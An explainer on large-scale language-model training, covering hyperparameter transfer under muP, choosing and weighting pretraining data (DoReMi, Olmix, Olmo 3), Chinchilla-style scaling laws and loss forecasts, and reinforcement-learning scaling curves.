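The scheme divides each layer's contribution to the running total by the network's depth raised to a power between one half and one. Reflection divides by the square root, which is a power of one half. An earlier team had reported that transfer got worse at one half. The Apple researchers found that both ends of the range worked, and that one half gave a slightly lower loss on their largest model. They also point out that the earlier team's published code applied one of Adam's settings uniformly, against that team's own recommendation.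 No single depth rule fits every network. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which the learning rate falls as depth to the power −3/2, so a network four times deeper uses one eighth the rate.

**Run length.** *Tensor Programs V* reported that settings carry over to longer training runs, and its GPT-3 searches on 4 billion and 16 billion tokens found similar settings. In the Apple experiments, the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. By that rule, the best rate should have halved between the two GPT-3 searches, but that change would be easy to miss when varying six settings at once and letting the learning rate range over a factor of a thousand. The best rate at 300 billion tokens would also be about four times lower than at 16 billion, so overlooking the effect of run length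 may have contributed to the divergences.

The exact exponent matters a lot when extrapolating to much longer runs. Earlier work that the Apple researchers cite found exponents from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on model size. For a run 100 times longer, an exponent of 0.3 would cut the rate fourfold and one of 0.7 would cut it 25-fold. The Apple team also tried 4,842 ways of lowering the rate over time, at five run lengths. The best schedule for a short run never matched the start of the best schedule for a longer one, so a developer can't find the best schedule by tuning the start of a run.

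**Weight decay.** At each step, AdamW shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight-decay setting. muP makes the hidden layers' learning rate 16 times lower in a model 16 times wider, so the shrinkage is also 16 times weaker unless weight decay is raised to compensate. *Tensor Programs V* advised keeping weight decay constant as width grows, but warned that settings of this kind tend not to transfer well. The Apple scheme and the proof by Ma and colleagues both use a weight decay for the hidden weights that grows in proportion to width. Keeping it constant may explain some of the earlier problems with transfer.

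**Separate settings for each part.** muP already gives different layers different learning rates, so the Apple team tested whether tuning them separately would help. It searched over settings for 13 kinds of weights on a model with 50 million weights. With the best shared settings, that model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. The team then used the separate settings, without further tuning, on a model with 1.3 billion weights and 420 times the compute. They still helped, but the advantage fell to a factor of about 1.3. The researchers don't know whether the settings transferred imperfectly or the advantage really shrinks in larger models.

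All the Apple experiments used one text collection and one shape of learning-rate schedule. *Tensor Programs V* had already warned that settings might not carry over to different data or tasks, so a developer who changes the data mixture between the small proxy model and the large target model can't count on the rules.

Settings outside the original scheme need their own rules. In *σTransfer*, Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026) studied a number that controls how much uncertainty a statistical method attaches to a trained network's predictions. Even under muP, its best value changed with network width until they derived a separate correction for it.

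### Fitting a rule instead of deriving one

Many developers fit a formula to the best learning rates in their own small runs. Reflection's formula is one example. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared a fitted formula with muTransfer on mixture-of-experts models at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

For the formula, they trained models of 550 million to 3 billion total weights at a range of learning rates for about 120 billion tokens, and used fitted loss curves to estimate the best rate for longer runs. The result was

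best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A model ten times larger should use about 60% of the old rate, and a run on ten times the data about 45%.

The muTransfer settings came from a search over learning rates and starting weight sizes on a proxy of 2 billion weights, scaled up using muP with later extensions for depth, weight decay and run length. MuTransfer and the fitted formula each supplied settings for a model of 4 billion weights and one of 12 billion, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The formula gave better results at both sizes. After a further 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, the 4-billion model scored 43.5% with the formula and 42.2% with muTransfer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test in English. On a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

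Zhou and colleagues then checked whether their models had the problem that muP solves. With ordinary settings, attention scores and outputs did not blow up as width grew. When they left QK-norm out of the calculation, the attention scores did grow with width, as *Tensor Programs V* had described. QK-norm had therefore already removed much of the instability that muP addresses.

The result is evidence against using muTransfer as a package, but it doesn't show that the width rule is wrong. The package's run-length rule came from the Apple team, who had tested it only with a gradually declining learning rate and warned that it might be specific to that schedule. The Shanghai runs held the rate constant and lowered it at the end, so some of muTransfer's deficit may come from the run-length rule.

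The two teams also disagree about separate learning rates. Zhou and colleagues tuned a separate rate for each of four groups of weights and found almost no benefit, with losses within 0.01 of each other. But they put all the hidden weights in one group, and the Apple team had found that most of the benefit came from using different rates for different parts of the hidden layers. Even a difference of 0.01 matters, because on the example loss curve used earlier, with a reducible loss of 1.0 and an exponent of −0.1, it matches the gain from about 10% more compute.

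A fitted formula may not hold beyond the runs it was fitted to. Over a nearly tenfold increase in size, the K2 Team's rule lowered the learning rate by a factor of 2.7, while the Shanghai exponent would lower it by a factor of 1.7. The models, data and batch sizes differ, so each may be right for its own recipe, but neither would be safe to use with another.

Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026), in *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, raise a different objection to muP. They argue that it only moves the tuning elsewhere, because every new architecture needs a new proxy and a new search. Their method rescales pairs of weight matrices after every step so that the rows or columns keep a fixed length, and stores the removed scale in a separate set of numbers. The size of the weights is then known in advance, so they can set the learning rate from the shape of each layer and a single constant. They chose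 that constant from five candidates on image classifiers with at most 9.5 million weights, then reused it unchanged to train language models of up to 1.3 billion weights. The results were competitive with ordinary training that had its own search at each size.

These experiments used far less compute than a frontier run. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per training token, the Apple team's largest transfer used about 1/10,000 of the compute of the K2 flagship's pretraining, and the Shanghai team's largest model used about 1/500. The 6.7-billion-weight model of 2022 used about 1/180, more than any of the newer tests described here. Zhou and colleagues say they did not look for the size at which either method stops working.

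### How much of this is engineering

In slides about *Tensor Programs V*, Yang compares large models to the Manhattan Project and the space program, where each test was so expensive that long theoretical calculation had to come first. The comparison holds up for the width rule. The factor of n in the hidden layers follows from counting the terms in a sum, and it let a team work out in advance how to convert the settings of a model 16 times narrower. Developers adopt most changes without such a calculation.

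The base values, however, came from 467 random draws, more than a fifth of which failed. Microsoft's *µTransfer* announcement quotes an endorsement of muP as a step toward "removing some of the black magic from scaling". "Some" seems about right, because the theory helps to train a given design at a larger size, but it doesn't help to decide which data to use, how many experts to include or whether a new form of attention is worth having.

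The theory is also less complete than the practice. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) recounts that Yang and Hu observed that good settings stabilize as width grows, and that they or others conjectured why. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) credits Hayou with proving that the best learning rate converges for deep linear networks when every step uses the whole dataset. These networks are simplified and lack the nonlinear steps that real models need. Convergence alone also doesn't guarantee that a small proxy will be accurate enough to be useful. In practice, developers train wider models for longer, which changes the limit that the theory relies on.

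Still, steady improvement with size depends partly on how people scale the settings. In *Tensor Programs V*, wider models trained with the usual scaling and a high learning rate could do strictly worse than narrower ones. Under muP, with one fixed set of settings, wider models matched or beat narrower ones at nearly every point in training, across widths from 256 to 32,768. Gradient descent was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the scaling.

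muTransfer also depends on something that nobody had explained in 2022. The proxy must be wide enough for its best settings to match the target's, but if its abilities matched as well, there would be no reason to train the target. In practice a width of about 256 was enough for the settings, while the loss kept improving at much greater widths. A small model can therefore be a good guide to the large model's learning rate and a poor guide to what the large model will be able to do.

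## Choosing and weighting the training data

With muP, a developer can calculate how the learning rate should change as a model gets wider, but nobody has a comparable calculation for the training text. Developers experiment to find out which documents to keep, how much of each source to use and when in the run to use it. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, describes this process in unusual detail in *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of open models with up to 32 billion weights.

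### From web crawl to training text

The team began with 104 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, an organization that archives public pages, and threw most of it away.

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from the crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After simple rules | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
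| In the final training mixture | 3.15 billion |

The simple rules removed pages that came from blocked sites, were very short or very long, were full of symbols or spam phrases, or weren't in English.

Duplicates are common because the same page turns up in many crawls and on many sites. A program finds exact copies by giving each text a short fingerprint that only identical texts share. For near copies, it uses fingerprints that similar texts are likely to share, then compares the candidates directly and keeps the most recent copy. The last pass searched within documents for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as menus and footers. It removed few whole documents but 14% of the text.

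The team then used a trained classifier, a small, fast program that learns from examples to tell good documents from ordinary ones. The good examples were instruction data, plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations, and the ordinary examples were 30 gigabytes of web text. The team had therefore chosen to define "quality" as resemblance to a helpful answer. Another classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics. Each topic had 20 quality tiers, which gave the team 480 bins of text that it could use at different rates. In one example from the report, the bottom 40% of a topic is left out and the top 5% appears seven times.

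The finished mixture had 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. The team had 137 billion tokens of code and used 409 billion, so the model trained on the code about three times on average. It trained on the mathematical web pages more than four times, while the team left at least 45% of the cleaned web text unused.

### DoReMi, a mixture found by gradient

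People used to set each source's share of the training data by judgment, as in The Pile, a public collection of 22 sources. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) automated the choice at Google with *DoReMi*, which uses two small models. The first, called the reference, trains on a default mixture. The second, the proxy, then trains while the method keeps adjusting how much each source counts.

The adjustment depends on excess loss, which is the proxy's loss on a source's tokens minus the reference's loss on the same tokens, with zero for any token on which the proxy is ahead. A high loss by itself would be a poor guide, because some text is simply unpredictable and more of it would teach the model little. If the reference predicts a text well and the proxy doesn't, the text is learnable and the proxy hasn't learned it yet. At each step, the method computes

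new share ∝ old share × exp(η × excess loss)

where η is a step size that the team set to 1. It divides the results by their total so that the shares add up to one, then blends in a thousandth part of an equal split so that no source disappears. The proxy takes a gradient step on the loss, with each source counted according to its new share, and the cycle repeats. The final mixture is the average of the shares over all steps.

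Suppose there are three sources, each starting at a third:

| | Web pages | Code | Court rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess loss, round 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Share after round 1 | 41.5% | 30.7% | 27.8% |
| Excess loss, round 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Share after round 2 | 40.7% | 36.9% | 22.4% |
| Average of the two rounds | 41.1% | 33.8% | 25.1% |

In round 1 the exponentials for web pages, code and court rulings are 1.65, 1.22 and 1.11, which add up to 3.98, so web pages get 1.65/3.98, or 41.5%. In round 2 they are 1.22, 1.49 and 1. The web share falls slightly because the proxy now lags further on code than on web pages. Court rulings lose the most share because the proxy has caught up on them.

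The real search ran for 200,000 steps on two models of 280 million weights, and the team then trained a model of 8 billion weights on the resulting mixture. The search took 8% as much compute as training the large model. General web pages rose from 11% of the Pile's default mixture to 61% of the new one, and arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five language tests was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture, and it matched the default's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Its loss was also lower on all 22 sources, including those whose share the method had cut.

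DoReMi automates one decision in the training recipe, the share of data drawn from each source, with a search much like gradient descent. It adjusts the shares by gradient ascent on the excess loss while training a proxy model's weights by gradient descent on the same loss. People still chose the list of sources, the default mixture, the step size and the goal of improving whichever source lagged most.

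A proxy model with 1 billion weights favored a different collection of web text than the smaller proxy did. The 8-billion-weight model trained on the larger proxy's mixture did better than the one trained on the default mixture, but worse than the one trained on the smaller proxy's mixture. Xie and colleagues suspected that their optimizer works less well on larger proxies.

### What came after DoReMi

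Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, re-ran DoReMi at Meta with three different default mixtures, alongside other methods, on models of up to 4.1 billion weights. UniMax, a rule that needs no training runs, beat all of these methods. It gives each source the same number of tokens until a small source would need too many repeats, then caps that source and divides the remaining tokens among the others.

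Experiments still helped. When the Meta team trained one small model on each source and used the scores to adjust the UniMax shares, the new mixture beat UniMax. Nearly equal shares worked well when text was plentiful and badly when the run had to repeat text, while shares proportional to the size of each source did the opposite.

Many newer methods train a whole swarm of small models, each on its own fixed mixture, and fit a formula to the results. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, developed the version behind Olmo 3. They recommend at least three small models per source, plus three more. For each benchmark task, they measure the loss on the correct answers and fit

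predicted loss = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + …)

where each p is a source's share and c and the a's are fitted numbers. A negative a means that more of that source helps with that task. A solver then finds the mixture with the lowest average predicted loss, under a cap on how often any source can repeat.

Chen and colleagues also measured how small the test models can be by training small models and 1-billion-weight models on the same mixtures and comparing the rankings. Models with 1 million weights gave a rank correlation of 0.73, while those with 15 million or more reached about 0.9. Larger models did better when the solver had to stay fairly close to the natural proportions of the sources than when it solved the formula exactly, probably because an exact solution also exploits the errors in the fit.

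On models with 1 billion weights, a mixture from this method improved the benchmark loss by 11.6% over the natural proportions, and the best mixture reached the same final performance in a third as many steps. These gains are large, but they were measured on the same 52 tasks that the method was optimizing.

DoReMi's approach is still used when researchers want to run only one pair of small training runs. *ProMix* (2026), which presents a method for choosing robot training data, reports that a complete search with a 15-million-weight proxy took 11 GPU-hours.

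### How developers set mixtures in 2025 and 2026

For *Olmo 3*, the swarm had about five models per source, each with 30 million weights and trained on 3 billion tokens. The 24 web topics therefore took about 120 models, which by the usual estimate needed about 1/16,000 of the compute used to pretrain the 32-billion-weight model. The team worked in rounds because new sources kept arriving. It settled the balance among web topics first, then optimized the mix of programming languages, then added the PDFs.

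The resulting mixture contained far more science and software text than the web does, and more Python than Java. On test models with 1 billion weights, the loss on correct answers fell by an average of 0.056 bits per byte, where such models typically have a loss of around 0.8. It rose on 13 of 54 tasks, but never by more than 0.035. When the team set the solver to favor questions, mathematics or code, models trained on the resulting mixture did better in the chosen area.

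The published comparisons only go up to models with 1 billion weights, a thirtieth the size of the largest Olmo 3 model, so the evidence for the gain at full size is indirect.

Other developers use larger test models. *MergeMix* (2026) describes a mixture for the last stage of training that its developers found on a model with 8 billion weights. The same mixture beat a hand-tuned one on a model with 16 billion. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, fitted a formula that includes model size. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 12 million to 150 million active weights, used seven benchmarks to choose the shares of English, Chinese, code, mathematics and knowledge text, and tested the resulting mixture on a model with 1.2 billion active weights. That model averaged 53.2%, against 49.6% with the best human-designed recipe they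 found by searching directly on the large model.

### Synthetic text and the order of training

The Olmo 3 team pretrained only on natural text and saved exercises and worked answers for midtraining, a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens after pretraining. The team explains in *Olmo 3* that these datasets are too small to matter among trillions of tokens, and that they move benchmark scores so much that they would obscure the effects of other sources.

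About 58% of the midtraining tokens were synthetic. To make one set, the team started with the 7,500 practice problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and generated 100 similar problems for each, with solutions in Python and discussions in English. To make another, it had a language model rewrite mathematical web pages.

To test a candidate set, the team continued training a model on 5 billion tokens from the set mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and usually trained a second copy on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, the team tried 25 sources in 80 such runs and kept five. It then combined the sources it had kept from all subjects in full 100-billion-token trials, revising the mixture over five rounds.

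Two deliberately lopsided trials show how much this last stage can change a model:

| Midtraining text, besides web pages | Mathematics | Code | Questions with written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and instructions | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 73.1 |

The team more than doubled the model's mathematics score by choosing text that amounts to less than 2% of the length of pretraining. A specialist model would have scored higher, but the team accepted a lower score in exchange for better general knowledge.

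Developers can also change the mixture during pretraining. *RegMix-D* (2026) describes a schedule that does so several times. On a 1-billion-weight model, the schedule beat the fixed mixtures from DoReMi and from RegMix, an earlier swarm method. All 26 tested variants of the schedule beat RegMix, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on careful tuning. But a mixture that suits one stage may not suit the next. The Olmo 3 team tried its optimized mix of web topics in midtraining and dropped it after it did no better than the natural proportions.

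### How the choice goes wrong

**A mixture that suits a small model may not suit a large one.** In the experiments by Li and colleagues, larger models needed a greater share of knowledge text and less mathematics and code. A mixture tuned only on small models scored 51.4%, nearly two points below the one adjusted for model size. *Domain2Vec* (2025) instead found that mixtures ranked almost the same on models of 83 million and 1.6 billion weights, but that test mixed only two sources and judged the models by their loss. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) offers one way to reconcile the results: very small models predict general abilities well enough, but they haven't trained long enough to give useful signals about mathematics and code.

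Giving every candidate dataset the same training settings can also mislead, as it can when teams compare architectures. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a web collection with a more strictly deduplicated version of it, and a slight increase in the learning rate changed which one came out ahead. Across 23 collections, the ranking from a 125-million-weight model at a normal learning rate disagreed badly with the ranking from 1-billion-weight models tuned separately for each collection. When the team trained the small model at a tiny learning rate instead, the correlation rose above 0.95, even though a model trained this way would be useless as a language model. The effect of a very small step depends mostly on whether a text pushes the weights in a useful direction, whereas the effect of a larger step also depends on how the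 loss curves.

**Strict filtering can leave too little text.** If the Olmo 3 team had kept only the best 5% of its cleaned web text, it would have had about 0.4 trillion tokens to fill the 4.5 trillion that training drew from the web, assuming every quality tier holds the same amount of text. The model would have read everything about 11 times. Earlier work found that up to about four passes over the same text are roughly as good as new text, and that further passes help less and less. A sensible threshold therefore depends on the length of the run. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports that earlier filtering methods set their thresholds without considering compute.

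Short tests hide this problem. Suppose a curated source has 120 million tokens and makes up half of an 8-billion-token run. The model reads it about 33 times, but only twice in a test one sixteenth as long, so the curated text looks much better in the test than it will in the full run. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) measured this error on a model of 1.17 billion weights. The short test favored mixtures with at least 85% Wikipedia text, when the best mixture for the full run had at most 15%. Cutting the curated source to a sixteenth as well restores the 33 passes, and this brought the short test's estimate within 10 percentage points of the best mixture. But on a 30-million-weight model, the same correction made the estimate worse.

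**Test questions can leak into training text** because exercise collections often include benchmark material. The Olmo 3 team removed text that matched benchmarks from its midtraining data, including over 60,000 practice examples for DROP, a reading test. It then trained one model on the cleaned text and another on the original. The model trained on the original text scored higher on DROP and some other tests. Part of that difference may reflect extra practice rather than memorized answers, since the team had also removed the official practice questions from the cleaned text.

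All of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked into the training data, but the model trained on the leaked questions did worse on it than the model trained without them. Stanford's Marin team had seen the same thing and attributed it to the leaked questions being laid out differently from the test. So a developer who finds test questions in the training data can't tell from that alone how much they raised a score, or whether they raised it at all.

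**Developers can tune the data to the benchmarks.** *OLMoE* (2024), the report on an earlier Allen Institute model, attributes its especially large gain on the MMLU test to a web collection whose creators had selected data partly by MMLU scores. The Olmo 3 team set aside four benchmarks that it didn't run until after the release. On one of these, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight model scored 29.6 and its predecessor 22.0, about the same improvement as on the mathematics tests used in development. But its lead over Marin's model of the same size was 12.6 points on the development tests and only 2.9 on the held-out one. The tests differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the lead was specific to the tests used in development.

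### What developers control, and what they don't

Developers have a lot of control over a model's training data and, as the lopsided midtraining runs show, over its strengths as a result. But they don't choose the internal solution that gradient descent finds to fit that data, and sometimes it isn't the one they intended.

The Olmo 3 team wanted instruction examples in midtraining so that the model would be easier to turn into an assistant later. Chat data usually has special markers, each a single token, that show where a speaker's turn begins and ends. When the team trained on examples with these markers, the model began to produce them in its own answers, and its GSM8K score dropped from 49.4 to 0, mainly because the grading program could no longer find the answers. With the same chat layout written in ordinary words, the score was 46.0. The result makes sense in hindsight, since pretraining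 had never used those tokens and the new text was full of them, but the team found it by testing. The team then removed both the markers and the layout.

The same data does not always produce the same model, either. The team ran midtraining for its 32-billion-weight model twice with different random seeds, and the two models differed by 1.3 points on the mathematics tests overall and by about 3 on one of them. Averaging their weights produced a third model that beat both in mathematics, so the two had probably learned partly different things.

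Gradient descent also determines how much of the network goes to each subject. Li and colleagues trained small, medium and large models on the same mixture of mathematics and knowledge text. Going from small to large reduced the mathematics loss 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium, and the knowledge loss 4.3 times as much. They concluded from the losses, without looking inside the networks, that training had divided the extra capacity unevenly between the subjects. This inference assumes that both subjects would otherwise improve with size at similar rates.

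## Predicting the large run and correcting it while it trains

After settling the architecture, hyperparameters and data, a team decides how large the model will be and how long to train it. The team bases these choices on a scaling law, a formula fitted to many small runs and used to estimate how well the large model will perform at the end of training. The team then watches the large run and steps in when something goes wrong.

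### Dividing a compute budget

The curve that developers use in ablations has one input, compute. Choosing between a larger network and a longer run takes a formula with two inputs, and the standard one comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss, E is the irreducible loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text.

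To fit the formula, a team trains models of many sizes on many amounts of text and records each final loss. A program then searches for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measurements. *Skaling* (2026), which compares several such formulas, used one grid of 404 runs, with 25 model sizes and 55 amounts of text. Developers choose N and D, but they can only measure α and β, which describe how training responds to more weights and more text.

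Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted DeepMind's formula for Epoch AI. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a published chart by reading the color of each dot, which stood for its loss. Their result was

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Compute is about 6ND, so with a fixed budget C, a larger network means less text. Substituting D = C/(6N) and finding where the slope of the loss is zero gives the best size:

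N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

With the refitted constants, this is 0.1196 × (C/6)^0.5126. For a budget of 6 × 10²³ operations, C/6 is 10²³, and the best model has about 74 billion weights. The budget then pays for 10²³ / 74 billion, or about 1.36 trillion tokens. The same budget could also go into a much larger or much smaller model:

| Weights | Tokens | Tokens per weight | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
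|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.36 trillion | 1.3 | 0.050 | 0.124 | 1.991 |
| 74 billion | 1.36 trillion | 18 | 0.080 | 0.076 | 1.973 |
| 20 billion | 5 trillion | 250 | 0.126 | 0.047 | 1.990 |

The loss differs by less than 1% across a fourteenfold range of sizes. But loss falls so slowly with compute that a well-divided run could reach 1.991 with only about 54% of the budget.

### A rule that misled at large sizes

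The 280-billion-weight row resembles what labs were doing before 2022. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) advised training very large models on a modest amount of text and stopping well before the loss leveled off. In the paper's fit, the best number of weights grew as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the number of tokens grew as C^0.27. A developer with 10,000 times more compute would therefore make the model about 830 times as large and train it on only 12 times as much text.

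Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, by a factor of 100 each in this example. They tested the rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's 280-billion-weight Gopher, but with 70 billion weights and four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

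Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the gap between the earlier rule and Chinchilla's to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the token table out of their weight counts. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion other weights. By Pearce and Song's fitted relation, the table makes up 83% of a model with 1 million other weights, about half of one with 10 million, and under 5% of one with 1 billion. When the counted weights grow 1,000-fold, from 1 million to 1 billion, the whole model grows only about 180-fold. Kaplan's count therefore made the best size appear to rise much faster with compute than it did.

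Pearce and Song checked this on five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million weights. For the same runs, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted every weight and 0.74 when they left out the embedding table.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the gap this explains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the gap to Kaplan's use of runs that had not converged. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes a study that found three other causes, including optimizer settings that should have changed with model size. Pearce and Song tested one explanation of this kind, Chinchilla's denser set of run lengths, and found that it moved the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, in the wrong direction.

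The Chinchilla formula also had a mistake. Its original constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, although the team trained Chinchilla on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting program had stopped too early, and one of the lead authors confirmed it. The program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, so the remaining error looked small enough to stop. The mistake did little harm to the model because the team had also estimated the best ratio by two other methods, and both gave about 20.

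A formula can also fit a team's runs well and still predict poorly because the team chose the wrong runs. Reflection's ladder, like many others, kept the number of tokens per weight constant. Along such a ladder, N and D rise together, and since α and β are nearly equal, the size term and the text term shrink almost in step, so the fit can't separate their contributions to the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested how well such fits predict runs at other ratios. The Chinchilla formula accounted for 78% of the variation in their loss on average, and Kaplan's for 50%. A fixed-ratio ladder can be used to compare two recipes, but it is a poor basis for deciding how to split the budget between model size and text.

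### Why developers train past the optimum

Recent large models train for much longer than the 20-token rule suggests. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion active weights, pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, or about 860 per active weight. The company runs most of its architecture ablations at 100 to 200 tokens per active weight, which it considers close to the optimum for its design. It deliberately trains its main models at 500 to 1,000.

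The reason is the compute needed to use the model afterward. In the table above, the 20-billion-weight model reaches a loss of 1.990. A run that divided its compute well between weights and training tokens could reach the same loss with 55 billion weights and only 56% of the training compute, but the larger model would then need 2.7 times as much arithmetic for every token it processed in use. Using a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, compared with six in training, which also computes the gradient. At that rate, the smaller model's savings in use offset its extra training compute after about 3.8 trillion tokens. The 20-token rule minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute and doesn't account for the compute used afterward.

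The ratio also depends on which weights one counts, as it did for Kaplan. Microsoft's model has 962 billion weights in total, which gives about 31 training tokens per weight. Neither ratio compares directly with the rule of 20, which came from models that use all their weights for every token.

### How accurate loss forecasts are

OpenAI made the best-known early forecast. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the simpler formula L = aC^b + c to models trained the same way as GPT-4 but with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very close, but outsiders couldn't repeat the exercise because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

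OpenAI claimed only that it could predict "some aspects" of performance. It also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of what remained hard to predict. In this task, a model judges whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the result. Larger models had been getting worse at it, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

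Marin has since made forecasts that outsiders can check. Its *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* documents one model from Delphi, a family built for fitting scaling laws. The team published its prediction for the largest run, which trained a model with 25 billion weights on 600 billion tokens using 10²³ operations. The prediction used 1/300 of the run's compute, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the predicted value.

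A forecast's error can look small as a percentage of total loss, because most of the loss at this scale is irreducible. With Besiroglu's constants, a 300-fold increase in compute up to 10²³ operations lowers the loss from about 2.41 to 2.03. An error of 0.2% is about one hundredth of that drop, which is impressive, but it is also as large as the effect of changing compute by about 10%.

Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that a later mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion weights landed within 1% of its predicted loss. Using the same constants, a full 1% difference in loss corresponds to about a 1.7-fold difference in compute. The comparison is rough because Marin's data and design differ from DeepMind's, but an error that large would hide many of the gains developers look for in ablations.

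Forecasts also assume that people tune every run well. Delphi's recipe adjusted the learning rate for model size and lowered it for longer runs, using an exponent of 0.3. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that an earlier survey found laws fitted to small models unreliable, but reports that with rigorous tuning the laws hold even for models with a few million weights, though extrapolating them still takes care. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which extends the formula to runs that repeat their text, fitted it to models of 14 and 30 million weights and then predicted losses for models of up to 600 million.

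### From loss to test scores

A loss forecast doesn't directly predict a model's test score. On a multiple-choice test, a model earns a point if it gives the right answer a higher probability than any wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the most probable wrong answer 0.09, while a larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but doesn't earn the point. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of forecasting multiple-choice scores to this movement of probability among the wrong answers.

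Marin forecasts test scores in two steps. It first predicts the probability that the model will give to correct answers, which changes smoothly with compute. It then converts that probability into an accuracy, using a curve fitted to other developers' released models. Both steps are necessary because, below about 10²¹ operations, Delphi models score near chance even while the probabilities improve.

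The second step needs models that already do well on the test. A frontier developer doesn't have any, at least for the abilities that matter most to it, so it would have to extend the conversion curve beyond the range released models have reached.

### Can reinforcement learning be forecast?

Pretraining forecasts don't cover reinforcement learning, which has taken a growing share of compute. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, used over ten times as much of it as o1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a comparable law. They trained models to solve mathematics problems and measured the pass rate, the share of answers that were correct, on 1,000 problems held out from the training set. A pass rate can't go above 100%, so they fitted a curve that flattens out:

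pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_half/C)^s)

C is the compute used so far, C_half is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s sets how steep the curve is.

The ceiling matters most in a long run. Suppose two recipes both start at a pass rate of 15%, with s = 1. Recipe X has a ceiling of 52% and makes half its gain in 2,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 61% but takes 5,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 2,000 hours, X leads by 34% to 28%. After 45,000 hours, Y leads by 56% to 50%. A developer who picked the leader after 2,000 hours would choose the worse recipe for the long run.

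In one of the team's experiments, calculating the model's output layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Reinforcement learning compares the probabilities that two separate programs compute for the same answer, so small rounding differences between them distort the updates. Changing the training objective also raised the ceiling. A better method for keeping the chips busy mostly got the model to about the same ceiling sooner.

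For its final recipe, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-weight model and extended it to 100,000. The measured pass rates stayed close to the extended curve. In a similar test on a larger mixture-of-experts model, the team extended the curve from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

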